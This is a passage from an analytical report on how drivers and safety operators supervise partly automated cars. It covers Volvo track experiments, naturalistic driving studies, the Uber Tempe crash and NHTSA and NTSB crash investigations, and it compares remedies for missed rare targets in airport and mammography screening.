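The vigilance decrement does not apply to a driver who is looking at a rubbish bag and wondering whether the car will avoid it, because that driver has already detected the bag. The experiments also could not have measured an effect of time, because they had no comparison group that met the obstacle after five minutes. Automation complacency, in the sense of reduced checking, does not describe a driver who is watching the road with both hands on the wheel.

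The low-prevalence effect is a closer match if the target is the car's failure to respond rather than the bag. On that reading, the drivers were looking for something they had seldom or never seen in that car, and they demanded too much evidence before acting. But in experiments on rare targets, people are unsure whether a target is present, which a better look at the scene would usually settle. These drivers were wrong about what the car would do, and a better look at the bag would not have corrected them. Neither would a rest break or more frequent obstacles, if the car had dealt with every obstacle until then.

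For some people, half an hour of smooth driving seems to have outweighed training that should have corrected a false belief about the car. In the second experiment, a failure during the drive did not appear to reduce later collisions. The car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing before it steered itself back. When the rubbish bag appeared 15 minutes later, five of the 16 hit it, about the same share as among drivers whose car had not made that error.

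This counts somewhat against the prediction that a recent failure makes drivers more prepared for the next one, although the group was small and had received less training. Drivers may also have learned from the drift that they could wait, because the car corrected its own mistake if they did. Even a driver who learned to watch the steering had no particular reason to expect the car not to respond to a bag in the road.

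The 28% crash rate is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash in traffic, because the track had no other traffic and researchers sat in the car, one of them as a backup safety driver. Some participants said afterwards that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous. No group drove manually, so the experiments cannot show how many people would have hit the bag without automation. The drivers' explanations are more informative than the crash rate, because someone driving an ordinary car has no reason to wait for it to steer around a bag.

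## Partly automated cars and test vehicles on public roads

The drivers on Volvo's test track spent half an hour in an automated car with researchers on board. Owners use such cars for months with nobody checking on them, and a safety driver may repeat the same route dozens of times. Evidence about how owners and safety drivers supervise comes from recordings of ordinary trips and from crash investigations. Serious failures are very rare in the recordings, which cover many hours of supervision, but make up nearly all of the crash files.

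### Weeks of driving on camera

In a naturalistic driving study, people drive where and when they like in cars fitted with cameras and sensors. The *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) is a large project of this kind and includes hundreds of hours of data on where drivers look while the car drives itself.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers, worked with MIT on a trial of Volvo's Level 2 system. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement over a month. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but not steering, had a smaller effect.

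The second ratio may be less alarming than it looks. People seldom let go of the wheel in an ordinary car, because it would soon leave its lane, so even occasional hands-free driving with partial automation produces a large ratio. A driver with both hands in their lap may still be watching the road closely.

Some changes in drivers' behaviour appear as soon as they turn on the automation, and others develop over weeks. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after they engaged Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, glances downwards and at the centre console rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. *How drivers adapt to partial automation safeguards over time* observed 14 people new to partial automation during a month with a Tesla. They learned to respond faster to the car's reminders to pay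 attention, but also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things.

Neither pattern looks like a vigilance decrement. One appears within moments of switching on the automation, which is too early for a decrement. The other builds up over a month despite dozens of breaks between trips, whereas half an hour's rest was enough for a full recovery in Mackworth's experiment. Growing trust in the car better explains the slow change, although drivers may also have become used to the cameras.

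Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) reviewed research for the British government in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*. They concluded that attention falls with partial automation and falls further when drivers may take their hands off the wheel, though they found little research that directly compared hands-on and hands-off systems. They also doubted whether American results would apply in Britain, where they think drivers are much less inclined to do other things at the wheel.

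In an IIHS survey of owners, 44% of people using Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, said that the car had at some point locked them out of the automation for ignoring its warnings, as did 38% of Autopilot users. Only 10% of Super Cruise users had never received a warning about inattention, compared with 38% of people using a Nissan system that shares the steering with the driver. Sharing the steering may keep people attentive, or Super Cruise may monitor drivers more strictly and so give more warnings to equally attentive drivers.

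Drivers can look away from the road more often without missing more hazards. A driver who looks at the navigation screen on an empty, straight road and watches closely at junctions may be dividing their attention sensibly. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* argues that nobody can know how inattention affects safety without first measuring how automation changes where drivers look.

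### Drivers who took over in time

The best evidence in drivers' favour also comes from MIT. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, by Lex Fridman and co-authors, examined whether drivers keep "functional vigilance", meaning that they notice critical signals and choose sensibly when to let the car drive. The researchers identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among 18,928 Autopilot disengagements. Several people judged each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they found no late or missed response. According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers had acted before the problem developed in about 91% of cases.

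If those situations were a random sample, the true rate of late responses would probably be below one in 2,900. But the researchers started from disengagements, so the sample was not random. The data would include a driver who looked up late and grabbed the wheel, but might leave out one who never noticed that the car had drifted over a line and came to no harm.

The tricky situations were also common. Autopilot drove 34.8% of the cars' 323,384 miles, or about 112,500 miles, with an average of one tricky situation about every 13 miles, or every 13 minutes at 60 miles an hour. These drivers were in much the same position as an instructor with an unreliable learner, so the comparison with instructors predicts that they would perform well. The paper acknowledges that Autopilot's imperfections may have kept drivers alert.

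The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* also objects to how the project recruited and trained drivers. It recruited Tesla owners through flyers, social networks and online forums, and enthusiasts may drive with particular care on camera. Other participants borrowed MIT's cars after a check of their driving record and more training than a buyer receives. Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article, discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that this affected his view of the work, but the points about recruitment and training do not depend on his opinion of Fridman.

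Niedermeyer also notes that the data contained no crashes, which is unsurprising in a sample of this size. Human drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, as noted earlier, so they would be expected to have about 0.2 crashes in 112,500 miles.

The MIT finding is compatible with the research on glances. Drivers may look away more often overall but still take over early where they have learned that the car performs poorly. The MIT study provides much less evidence about what happens when a car fails somewhere it has always worked, because drivers in the study rarely encountered such failures.

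### The trouble with crash rates

Tesla publishes crash rates per mile with and without automation, but these are hard to interpret as a measure of how well people supervise it. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that Tesla largely receives crash data only when an airbag or a similar device fires. Airbags deploy in just 18% of police-reported crashes. Comparing Tesla crashes with airbag deployments to all police-reported crashes in other cars would therefore make the Tesla look more than five times as safe, even if the two were equally safe.

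Most other manufacturers depend on customers to tell them about a crash, so comparing their totals with Tesla's is no better.

Drivers also use automation more on some roads than on others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads, and that automation makes no difference on either. If 90% of automated miles and 30% of manual miles are on motorways, there will be 1.3 crashes per million automated miles and 3.1 per million manual miles. The automated rate is less than half the manual rate only because more of the automated miles are on motorways.

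Crash counts also depend on when the automation must have been on for a crash to be included. In 55 of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver seems to have cancelled the automatic steering unintentionally, and 43 of these cars crashed less than five seconds later. A count limited to crashes with automatic steering on at impact would exclude them, even though the system had been steering moments before.

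Insurers can avoid some of these problems by comparing claims for the same model with and without the feature. This holds the car constant, but people who pay for the option may drive differently from other buyers, and a claim does not usually show whether the system was on. The effect is also diluted because claims include crashes that happened with the system off. If automation drives a third of the miles and reduces crashes on those miles by 15%, total claims fall by only about 5%, assuming that crashes are spread evenly over all miles. An insurer would need roughly 3,000 claims in each group for a difference that small to exceed the margin of error.

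Even a perfect crash rate would measure the combined performance of the car and its driver. The rate can be low because drivers catch the car's failures or because the car seldom fails, and only the first would be evidence that supervision works.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and a 44-year-old safety driver was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

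The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a test route. Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian, 350 feet ahead |
| 3.9 seconds | The car comes out of a bend, about 243 feet from the crash site |
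| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

The system tracked the pedestrian until the car hit her at 39 miles an hour, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. To reduce false alarms, Uber had also programmed the car to brake in an emergency only if that could prevent the collision altogether, and otherwise to rely on the operator. Uber had switched off Volvo's own automatic braking because the two systems' radars might interfere.

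The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the test system, but its records showed no such activity. Her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she had looked down towards it for nearly a third of that time. On an earlier pass along the same road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. At 45 miles an hour a car travels about a third of a mile in that time, and someone steering by hand would almost certainly have left the lane.

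When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, the company gave both jobs to one person, after introducing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. Uber said the change allowed it to run more cars. It also meant that the person watching the road sometimes had to look away to use the tablet, and that no colleague was there to notice if that person used a phone.

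The company had a camera pointing at every operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. With so few checks, the number of offenders could have been much higher. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's video before the crash. Her record was clean, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

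Uber recommended a break every 2.5 hours but required one only after 4.5 hours of continuous driving. The European limit for screeners is 20 minutes. The Uber division that ran the tests had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in that job.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It described prolonged visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against such complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

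Time on watch cannot explain what happened, because the programme was already playing when the car reached the public road, so the operator had stopped doing the job before any vigilance decrement could begin. Her experience of the car is a more likely influence, because she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Green thinks complacency made her inattention predictable and calls the earlier runs uneventful, but operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Failures were not especially rare either, if Uber's cars needed an intervention about every 13 miles, as *Safety Drivers for Robocars* states. Perhaps she had learned that they seldom happened on this stretch.

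Green also disputes that an operator who was watching the road would have avoided the crash. He argues that many ordinary drivers would have failed to stop in the dark, and that drivers supervising automation react more slowly than those driving manually. In a 2009 simulator study he cites, manual drivers took about 0.9 seconds to respond to a car pulling into their lane, while supervising drivers took about 2.4 seconds.

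At the braking force that police measured, a car doing 44 miles an hour stops in about 70 feet, so an operator 243 feet away, at the end of the bend, had about 2.7 seconds to begin full braking. The NTSB calculated 1.9 seconds, but it seems to have subtracted the whole time needed to stop, as if the car kept its speed while braking. A typical supervisor in the simulator, who needed 2.4 seconds, would have been too late by the NTSB's figure but would just have stopped in time with 2.7 seconds and immediate full braking. A dark road could easily have used up the remaining margin, so Green may be right that a collision was likely, but an operator who was watching could at least have slowed the car before it hit the pedestrian.

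### Autopilot crashes

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2023, in which Autopilot was initially said to have been in use. It set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

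For 109 frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In a separate count of 135 incidents, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82%, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

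These figures suggest that brief hazards are not the whole explanation. A driver whose attention lapses for five seconds can still notice a hazard that stays in view for ten, so many of these drivers must have been inattentive for longer, or have seen the hazard and expected the car to deal with it. NHTSA's figures do not separate the two, but the fact that some drivers on Volvo's test track looked at the obstacle and still hit it suggests that both occur.

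NHTSA put much of the responsibility on Autopilot's design. It called Tesla an outlier among manufacturers for combining weak checks on the driver with automation that worked almost anywhere. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, while the other systems NHTSA tested allowed the adjustment and resumed. This gave drivers a reason to stop making small corrections, because they had to restart the system after each one.

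Tesla recalled every car equipped with Autopilot in December 2023, and NHTSA closed this investigation in April 2024.

### Two crashes in hands-free Fords

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary cars on motorways at night, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. The NTSB's investigation report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), contains unusually detailed records of what one driver did.

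That driver was travelling through San Antonio, Texas, at 75 miles an hour, following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane, and he had a clear view of it for about 12 seconds. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the car's central screen three times, for four seconds in total. Between and after these glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told police. The car's driver-monitoring system had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but rated him attentive during the final five seconds.

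The NTSB cites Kosovicheva and colleagues' finding that people watching clips a third of a second long miss most hazards when hazards are very rare. The comparison is fair because the driver's glances were about that short and he had little reason to expect a stopped car on a quiet motorway. Rarity may therefore help to explain why he missed the car in those glances, but it does not explain why the glances were so short.

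Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice prompted the same driver to put his hands back on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds each time. A driver who responds quickly to prompts can evidently still miss a failure that comes without one. One case proves little, but we would expect this result given the difference between complying with alarms and relying on their silence.

Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles an hour. At long range, its sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. In effect, Ford chose a strict criterion for the machine and left the driver to catch the stopped vehicles it missed. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. The car also had separate emergency braking, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such systems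 to recognise a stationary car reliably in these conditions.

The second driver, in Philadelphia, was driving at 72 miles an hour in a roadworks zone with a limit of 45. Alcohol had impaired her, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. Her case is therefore weak evidence of how sober drivers supervise automation, even though the monitoring system recorded her looking ahead for the last five seconds before the crash, like the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it.

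In both cases the NTSB attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. For the San Antonio driver, it inferred this from his glances, the earlier warnings and his familiarity with the system after more than 11,000 miles. The inference is plausible but hard to prove for one person, because people in ordinary cars also stare at navigation screens. Long, monotonous monitoring is unlikely to have caused his distraction, since the trip had lasted only 26 minutes and included several changes between manual and automated driving.

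The NTSB adopted its findings in March 2026 and asked for federal standards, better recording of crash data and changes to BlueCruise. Ford said the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. NHTSA had opened its own investigation, according to WardsAuto. The Philadelphia driver faced charges over the deaths, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

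### Why crash files cannot give a miss rate

Every driver in these files failed to prevent a crash, because investigators open files only on crashes. Suppose that 1,000 supervising drivers each come upon a stopped lorry that their car has not detected, and that 990 of them brake early enough to avoid it. If eight of the ten who crash never braked, an analyst with only the crash files will find that 80% of drivers did not brake, when the figure for all 1,000 drivers is 0.8%.

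Calculating a miss rate requires the number of automation failures that drivers caught as well as the number they missed. The files would show the same 100 crashes whether drivers faced 200 such failures and missed half, or faced 100,000 and missed one in a thousand.

The files are incomplete even as a record of crashes. Ford reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025. Ford learned of at least 16 from drivers or their representatives and marked only two as coming from the cars' data. The NTSB concluded that the national figures are probably not comprehensive. Deaths attract attention, so the missing crashes are likely to be milder and may include cases in which a driver noticed late and braked.

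The MIT recordings have almost the opposite bias, since they begin with moments when someone or something ended the automated driving. Combining the two sources would not produce a miss rate either, because they cover different drivers, roads and software versions.

### Supervision in 2026

Hands-free systems have removed most of the physical work of driving, but drivers must still watch the road. The version of BlueCruise in the two Fords allows hands-free driving at up to 80 miles an hour on approved motorways. It treats looking away for more than five seconds as distraction and warns the driver. GM's *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits* (2024) describes a similar system in Super Cruise, which tracks the driver's head and eyes with a camera and issues a series of alerts. Drivers must still notice for themselves any failure that the car does not report. Pnina Gershon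 of the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics warns that people adapt to these systems, and that a glance can meet the monitoring system's requirements without restoring the driver's attention to the road.

Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026) mentions that Ford plans to offer its first "eyes-off" system in 2028. If the car must sound an alert before it hands back control, the driver's task will change from looking for errors to responding to an alarm.

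When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people per car and gave the operator in the driver's seat no other task. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited its cars to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop. Other companies have instead removed the safety driver from some cars, as Nuro did with its Lucid test cars in November 2026.

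Removing the person from the car does not always end human supervision. Koopman describes the possibility of a remote supervisor who watches ten vehicles at once. If each car needed help once in 100 hours, the supervisor would see a problem about every ten hours, ten times as often as someone in a single car. But each car would get only a tenth of the supervisor's attention, and the supervisor could miss a silent failure in one car while looking at another. Remote staff who only answer requests from the cars have an easier job, but they offer no protection against a failure that the car does not recognise.

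Published intervention rates do not show how often owners or safety drivers face a real failure. The MIT data include at least one Autopilot disengagement every six miles, but fewer than half of these involved a tricky situation. Waymo's 2018 rate counts takeover requests, so it leaves out any failure that did not trigger one. A company's total can count an owner switching the system off to leave the motorway and a safety driver preventing a collision as one intervention each.

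## Trials of remedies at the checkpoint and in the car

Uber made several changes at once after the Tempe crash, so we cannot tell from its experience which of them helped. Researchers have tested many remedies separately, mostly on students searching still images. Several had no effect, and several that reduced misses also increased false alarms. Extra false alarms matter less in a car than at a checkpoint, but some of the most promising remedies rely on fake targets, which are much harder to insert into a drive than into an X-ray image.

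### Making people search for longer

People may miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, so researchers have tried to make them keep looking. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review several of these attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Researchers have made people wait before answering, shown them the display in two halves, and used an eye tracker to point out the parts they had not yet looked at, but none of these methods reduced the low-prevalence effect. Filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but did not shrink the gap between rare and common targets.

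The effect did disappear when Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. But a screener who did this would pick something out of every harmless bag. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people said whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back. People can evidently find the right object and still reject it, much as some drivers on Volvo's test track looked at the obstacle and did not steer.

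### Making threats seem more common

Threat image projection shows screeners fictional threats, which makes targets more frequent without putting anyone in danger. When a screener catches one, the software reveals at once that it was fictional. Many countries require the system, mainly for training and for checking individual performance. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain.

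In theory, the software should also make screeners readier to report real threats. US officers find about 3.2 firearms per million bags, whereas fictional threats appeared in about 2% of images in the European trial of long sessions. For an ideal observer with a d′ of 2.5, raising prevalence from 3.2 per million to 2% would lower the best criterion by 3.5, however misses and false alarms are weighted. Real screeners would shift their criterion much less, but even a fraction of that shift would prevent many misses.

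There is little direct evidence on the software's effects. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was better at airports that had adopted the software than at airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. However, the airports may have differed in other ways, and US performance data are classified.

Laboratory studies have tested the principle more carefully. In 2007 Wolfe's group had people search 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, 2% of which contained a threat. Interspersed among these were ten bursts of 40 bags with feedback, in which half the bags contained a threat. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that people then missed rare threats no more often than common ones. However, false alarms rose, and d′ stayed about the same. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* counts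 this as the only one of the group's seven remedies that improved detection of rare targets.

The bursts increased the number of bags by 40%, and their effect fades over a few dozen images, which a screener reading seven images a minute would get through in about five minutes. Bursts may help professionals more, however. In later studies of cytologists and newly trained TSA officers, the criterion became more lenient after bursts, and sensitivity also rose.

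Becker and colleagues tried scattering the extra targets through the task. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among similar-looking Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 "probe" displays, each with a T and feedback, raised the hit rate on the original displays about as much as a single burst did. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

Becker and colleagues suggest that the probes increased sensitivity, but they acknowledge that false alarms were too rare to calculate d′. As in the vigilance experiments, a more lenient criterion could have raised hits without a visible rise in false alarms. An eye-tracking experiment with 32 students provides better evidence. Hits rose from 68% to 76% when the task included probes, and the share of targets that students missed without looking at them fell from 18% to 12.5%. The students did not inspect more items before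 giving up, but they looked sooner at items that resembled the target most common in the probes.

That mechanism limits the remedy. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and probes that always contained the same letter did not help them detect the other. Wolfe's group had similarly found in 2007 that a water bottle appearing in 44% of displays did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. A library of fictional guns and knives might therefore do little to help screeners find gas cans, which students in O'Donnell and Wyble's experiment often missed when they were rare. But real weapons have more in common with each other than a T and an O do, so seeing some weapons may help screeners find others more than it helped students with letters in the laboratory.

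The probes were also frequent, raising the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25% in the first experiment. An airport that inserted a threat into every sixth bag would have long queues.

### Fake cancers or a second reader

BreastScreen Victoria, a screening programme in Australia, has two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe asked whether the second reader's time would be better spent reading images with fake cancers. In their alternative, only one person read each image first, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target. These "catch trials" raised target prevalence from 4% to 44%. The participants, mostly students, knew why the catch trials had been added.

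With simulated tumours, the hit rate probably rose, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Sensitivity was about the same as with two readers. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

Their experiments compared catch trials with another remedy, so the result suggests that catch trials can roughly make up for the loss of a second reader for the same amount of work, not that they had no effect. The evidence is weak either way, because only 14 people served as first readers in each experiment.

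A second reader helps less than it would if the two readers' errors were independent. With independent errors, two people who each miss 30% of targets would together miss only 9%. But suppose that half of the targets are hard, with a miss rate of 55%, and half are easy, with a miss rate of 5%. Each person still misses 30% overall, but together they miss about 15%. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Later experiments by Kunar's group were more favourable to double reading. Kunar and colleagues cite the 2007 study as evidence that double reading reduces the prevalence effect, while Becker and colleagues cite it as evidence that it may not.

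### Fake failures in a car

The closest equivalent to a fictional threat in a car would be a fake failure, such as deliberately drifting towards the edge of the lane to see whether the driver corrects it. Volvo's second track experiment came close to testing this. The car drifted halfway through the drive, but this did not seem to prepare drivers for the rubbish bag. One would expect this from the probe experiments, since the two failures had little in common.

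Fake failures could also teach drivers to wait, because the car would have to correct any error they ignored. A screener who misses a fictional bomb can be told clearly about the miss. A car could also tell a driver about a missed failure, but only after waiting long enough to be sure the driver had not noticed, and at 70 miles an hour it travels about 100 feet each second.

Even a very small risk from each fake failure would add up. If a million owners each drove 10,000 miles a year with automation and met a fake failure every 100 miles, there would be 100 million fake failures a year. If one in a million caused a crash, perhaps because a startled driver swerved, the practice would cause 100 crashes a year, which would have to be weighed against the crashes it prevented. Using a closed track or a simulator avoids this risk, but the probe effect might not last until the driver was back on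 the road.

Spoken prompts are a safer substitute. *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (Shipman, 2025) reports on experiments by Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng of North Carolina State University. According to NC State, participants supervised a partly automated car in a simulator over six drives. They received prompts about driving on some drives, everyday conversation on others, and neither on the rest.

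*Driving engagement in partially automated driving*, a summary of the work, reports that prompts about driving led people to react faster and crash less often when their other task was only mildly distracting. The prompts did not help when the other task was engaging and rewarding, which is when drivers most need help. Unlike probes, prompts do not make a failure seem more likely, so any benefit probably comes from drawing attention back to the road.

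### Rewards, warnings and false feedback

Paying people more for finding rare targets raises the cost of missing one, which should make their criterion more lenient. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) tested this online in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. Participants searched for three possible targets that appeared at different frequencies, and earned points that counted towards a £25 lottery. When the rarer targets earned more points, participants found them faster and missed fewer, but prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether reward helps at all.

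If a screener sees a real firearm about once in 750 hours of reading images, rewards for real finds would be too rare to affect how the screener checks the next bag. Rewards for finding the fictional threats that software inserts into the images would be more frequent, but screeners might then concentrate on the kinds of threat it tends to insert.

Kunar and colleagues tried to motivate students with false reports of their performance. After each block of mammograms, some students were told that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. These students then missed fewer cancers than students who received no report, but they took longer to clear a harmless image and raised more false alarms. d′ did not change significantly. In a second experiment, the reports exaggerated the students' false alarms as well as their misses. False alarms rose again, but misses did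 not fall reliably.

Students who were told that they were doing well rated their motivation highest, yet they missed as many cancers as students who received no report. Self-rated motivation is evidently a poor sign of careful searching. A false report would be hard to use with screeners, who can compare it with their actual scores on fictional threats.

Honest encouragement gave mixed results. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses in a search for letters but not in a search for cancers. Reading a passage about the medical importance of the task reduced the number of cancers students missed, with no detectable rise in false alarms. But the passage made students more willing to report a cancer (a more lenient criterion) and did not significantly improve their sensitivity (d′). With 20 people in each group, a small rise in false alarms could easily have gone undetected.

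The passage still worked better than the warning in Kosovicheva and colleagues' road-hazard experiment, which made no significant difference. Even a shift in criterion alone might be useful to a driver. Tripling false alarms would be intolerable in a breast-screening programme, but a driver who took over unnecessarily three times a day instead of once would lose very little.

### Choosing better searchers

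Because so many remedies had failed, Peltier and Becker looked for people who miss fewer rare targets. They tested 141 students and found that five measures, including visual working memory and vigilance, together accounted for more than half of the variation in performance when 10% of searches contained a target. The strongest predictor was how well a person searched when targets were common. This is convenient for employers, because a test with common targets is much shorter than one with rare targets. The prediction would probably be less accurate for people outside the original sample.

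Students who did well also took much longer to decide that nothing was there, so an airport that hired people like them might need more screeners. Companies can select safety drivers in a similar way, but carmakers cannot select their customers based on working memory.

### Breaks, crews and added tasks

Rest counters the vigilance decrement, which is the decline in detection over time on a task, but it does not prevent the misses that occur because targets are rare. Breaks helped Mackworth's observers but did not change detection among Buser's screeners. Drivers supervising automation are more likely than screeners to benefit, since their detection seems to fall with time.

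Waymo, the Google sister company that runs robotaxis, has evidence from a trial in 2012 and 2013 in which Google employees supervised an early system for automated motorway driving after two hours of training. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, reports that cameras recorded incautious behaviour in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes but in 11% of those under 15 minutes.

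Longer sessions also leave more time for a lapse, which accounts for part of the difference. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes and the risk per minute never changed, a session would have to last about an hour and a half for the risk to reach 66%. The paper does not give the average lengths, so the figures do not prove that behaviour deteriorated within a session. They suggest, however, that fewer people would lapse in any one session if sessions were shorter.

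Waymo now recommends that test operators take extra breaks whenever they feel tired, and that supervisors offer breaks to operators who show signs of fatigue. It also recommends moving tired operators to other work without penalty, so they have no reason to hide their fatigue.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in the car. Favaro and colleagues consider that safeguard insufficient against fatigue, because the second person can also get drowsy and sits to the side, without a clear view of the operator's face. Co-workers are also reluctant to report each other. Operators told Waymo that they timed their breaks to suit their partner, and some relied on the partner to notice their fatigue.

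These observations come from discussions with staff, and Waymo gives no comparison of crash or error rates for one-person and two-person crews. One-person crews are cheaper, so the company has a financial interest in the conclusion. Its reasons apply best to drowsiness, which is harder to see from the passenger seat than phone use.

Waymo's other remedy is to give operators more to do. They can comment on the car's driving or label what they see. If they haven't interacted with the system for a while, a voice may ask about the driving conditions, and they answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If they don't answer, they may get another question. If they miss that too, support staff may call them or they may be asked to pull over. Operators may ignore any question if the road needs their attention.

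If underload is the problem, tasks like these should help, and they also show quickly when an operator has stopped responding. But Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit to alertness is short-lived, and they report no figures on whether operators catch more failures. An operator who answers every question could still miss a silent failure.

### Do attention reminders restore attention?

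Owners have no support staff, so carmakers rely on a driver-monitoring system, a camera or sensor that checks whether the driver is attentive and issues warnings. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), the month-long study of 14 new Tesla users mentioned earlier, examined the effect of such warnings in detail. The cars monitored drivers by sensing force on the steering wheel rather than with a camera. If they sensed none, they displayed a message, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

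Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the cars issued 3,858 reminders, or one about every three miles. The table gives the estimated rates.

| Week | First-level reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

Drivers came to trigger the first reminder more often and answer it sooner, so a carmaker that looked only at the last column might wrongly conclude that they had become more attentive. In the periods around first-level reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the warnings became unpleasant.

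Each reminder had a modest immediate effect. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 48% of the ten seconds before a first-level reminder and 35% of the ten seconds after it. The study had no comparison group that received no reminders, so it cannot show whether attention would have declined further without them. The sample was also small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times a car disabled Autopilot.

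A month-long study of Volvo's system was no more encouraging. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that drivers in one of the study's three groups were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system.

As the collisions on Volvo's test track showed, a reminder can keep a driver's eyes on the road, but it does not correct a belief that the car will deal with whatever lies ahead. To find out whether reminders improve supervision, researchers would need to randomly assign drivers to stricter or more lenient monitoring and measure how they respond to a silent failure rather than to the next reminder.

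### The monitor's own misses and false alarms

A driver-monitoring system is itself a detector of inattention. In Mueller and colleagues' study, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel at 52% of the first-level reminders for which the video was clear enough to tell. If the system was meant to detect drivers with no hands on the wheel, more than half of these reminders were false alarms. Drivers responded anyway, presumably because they would otherwise have lost the use of Autopilot. Screeners usually face no such penalty for ignoring a false alarm.

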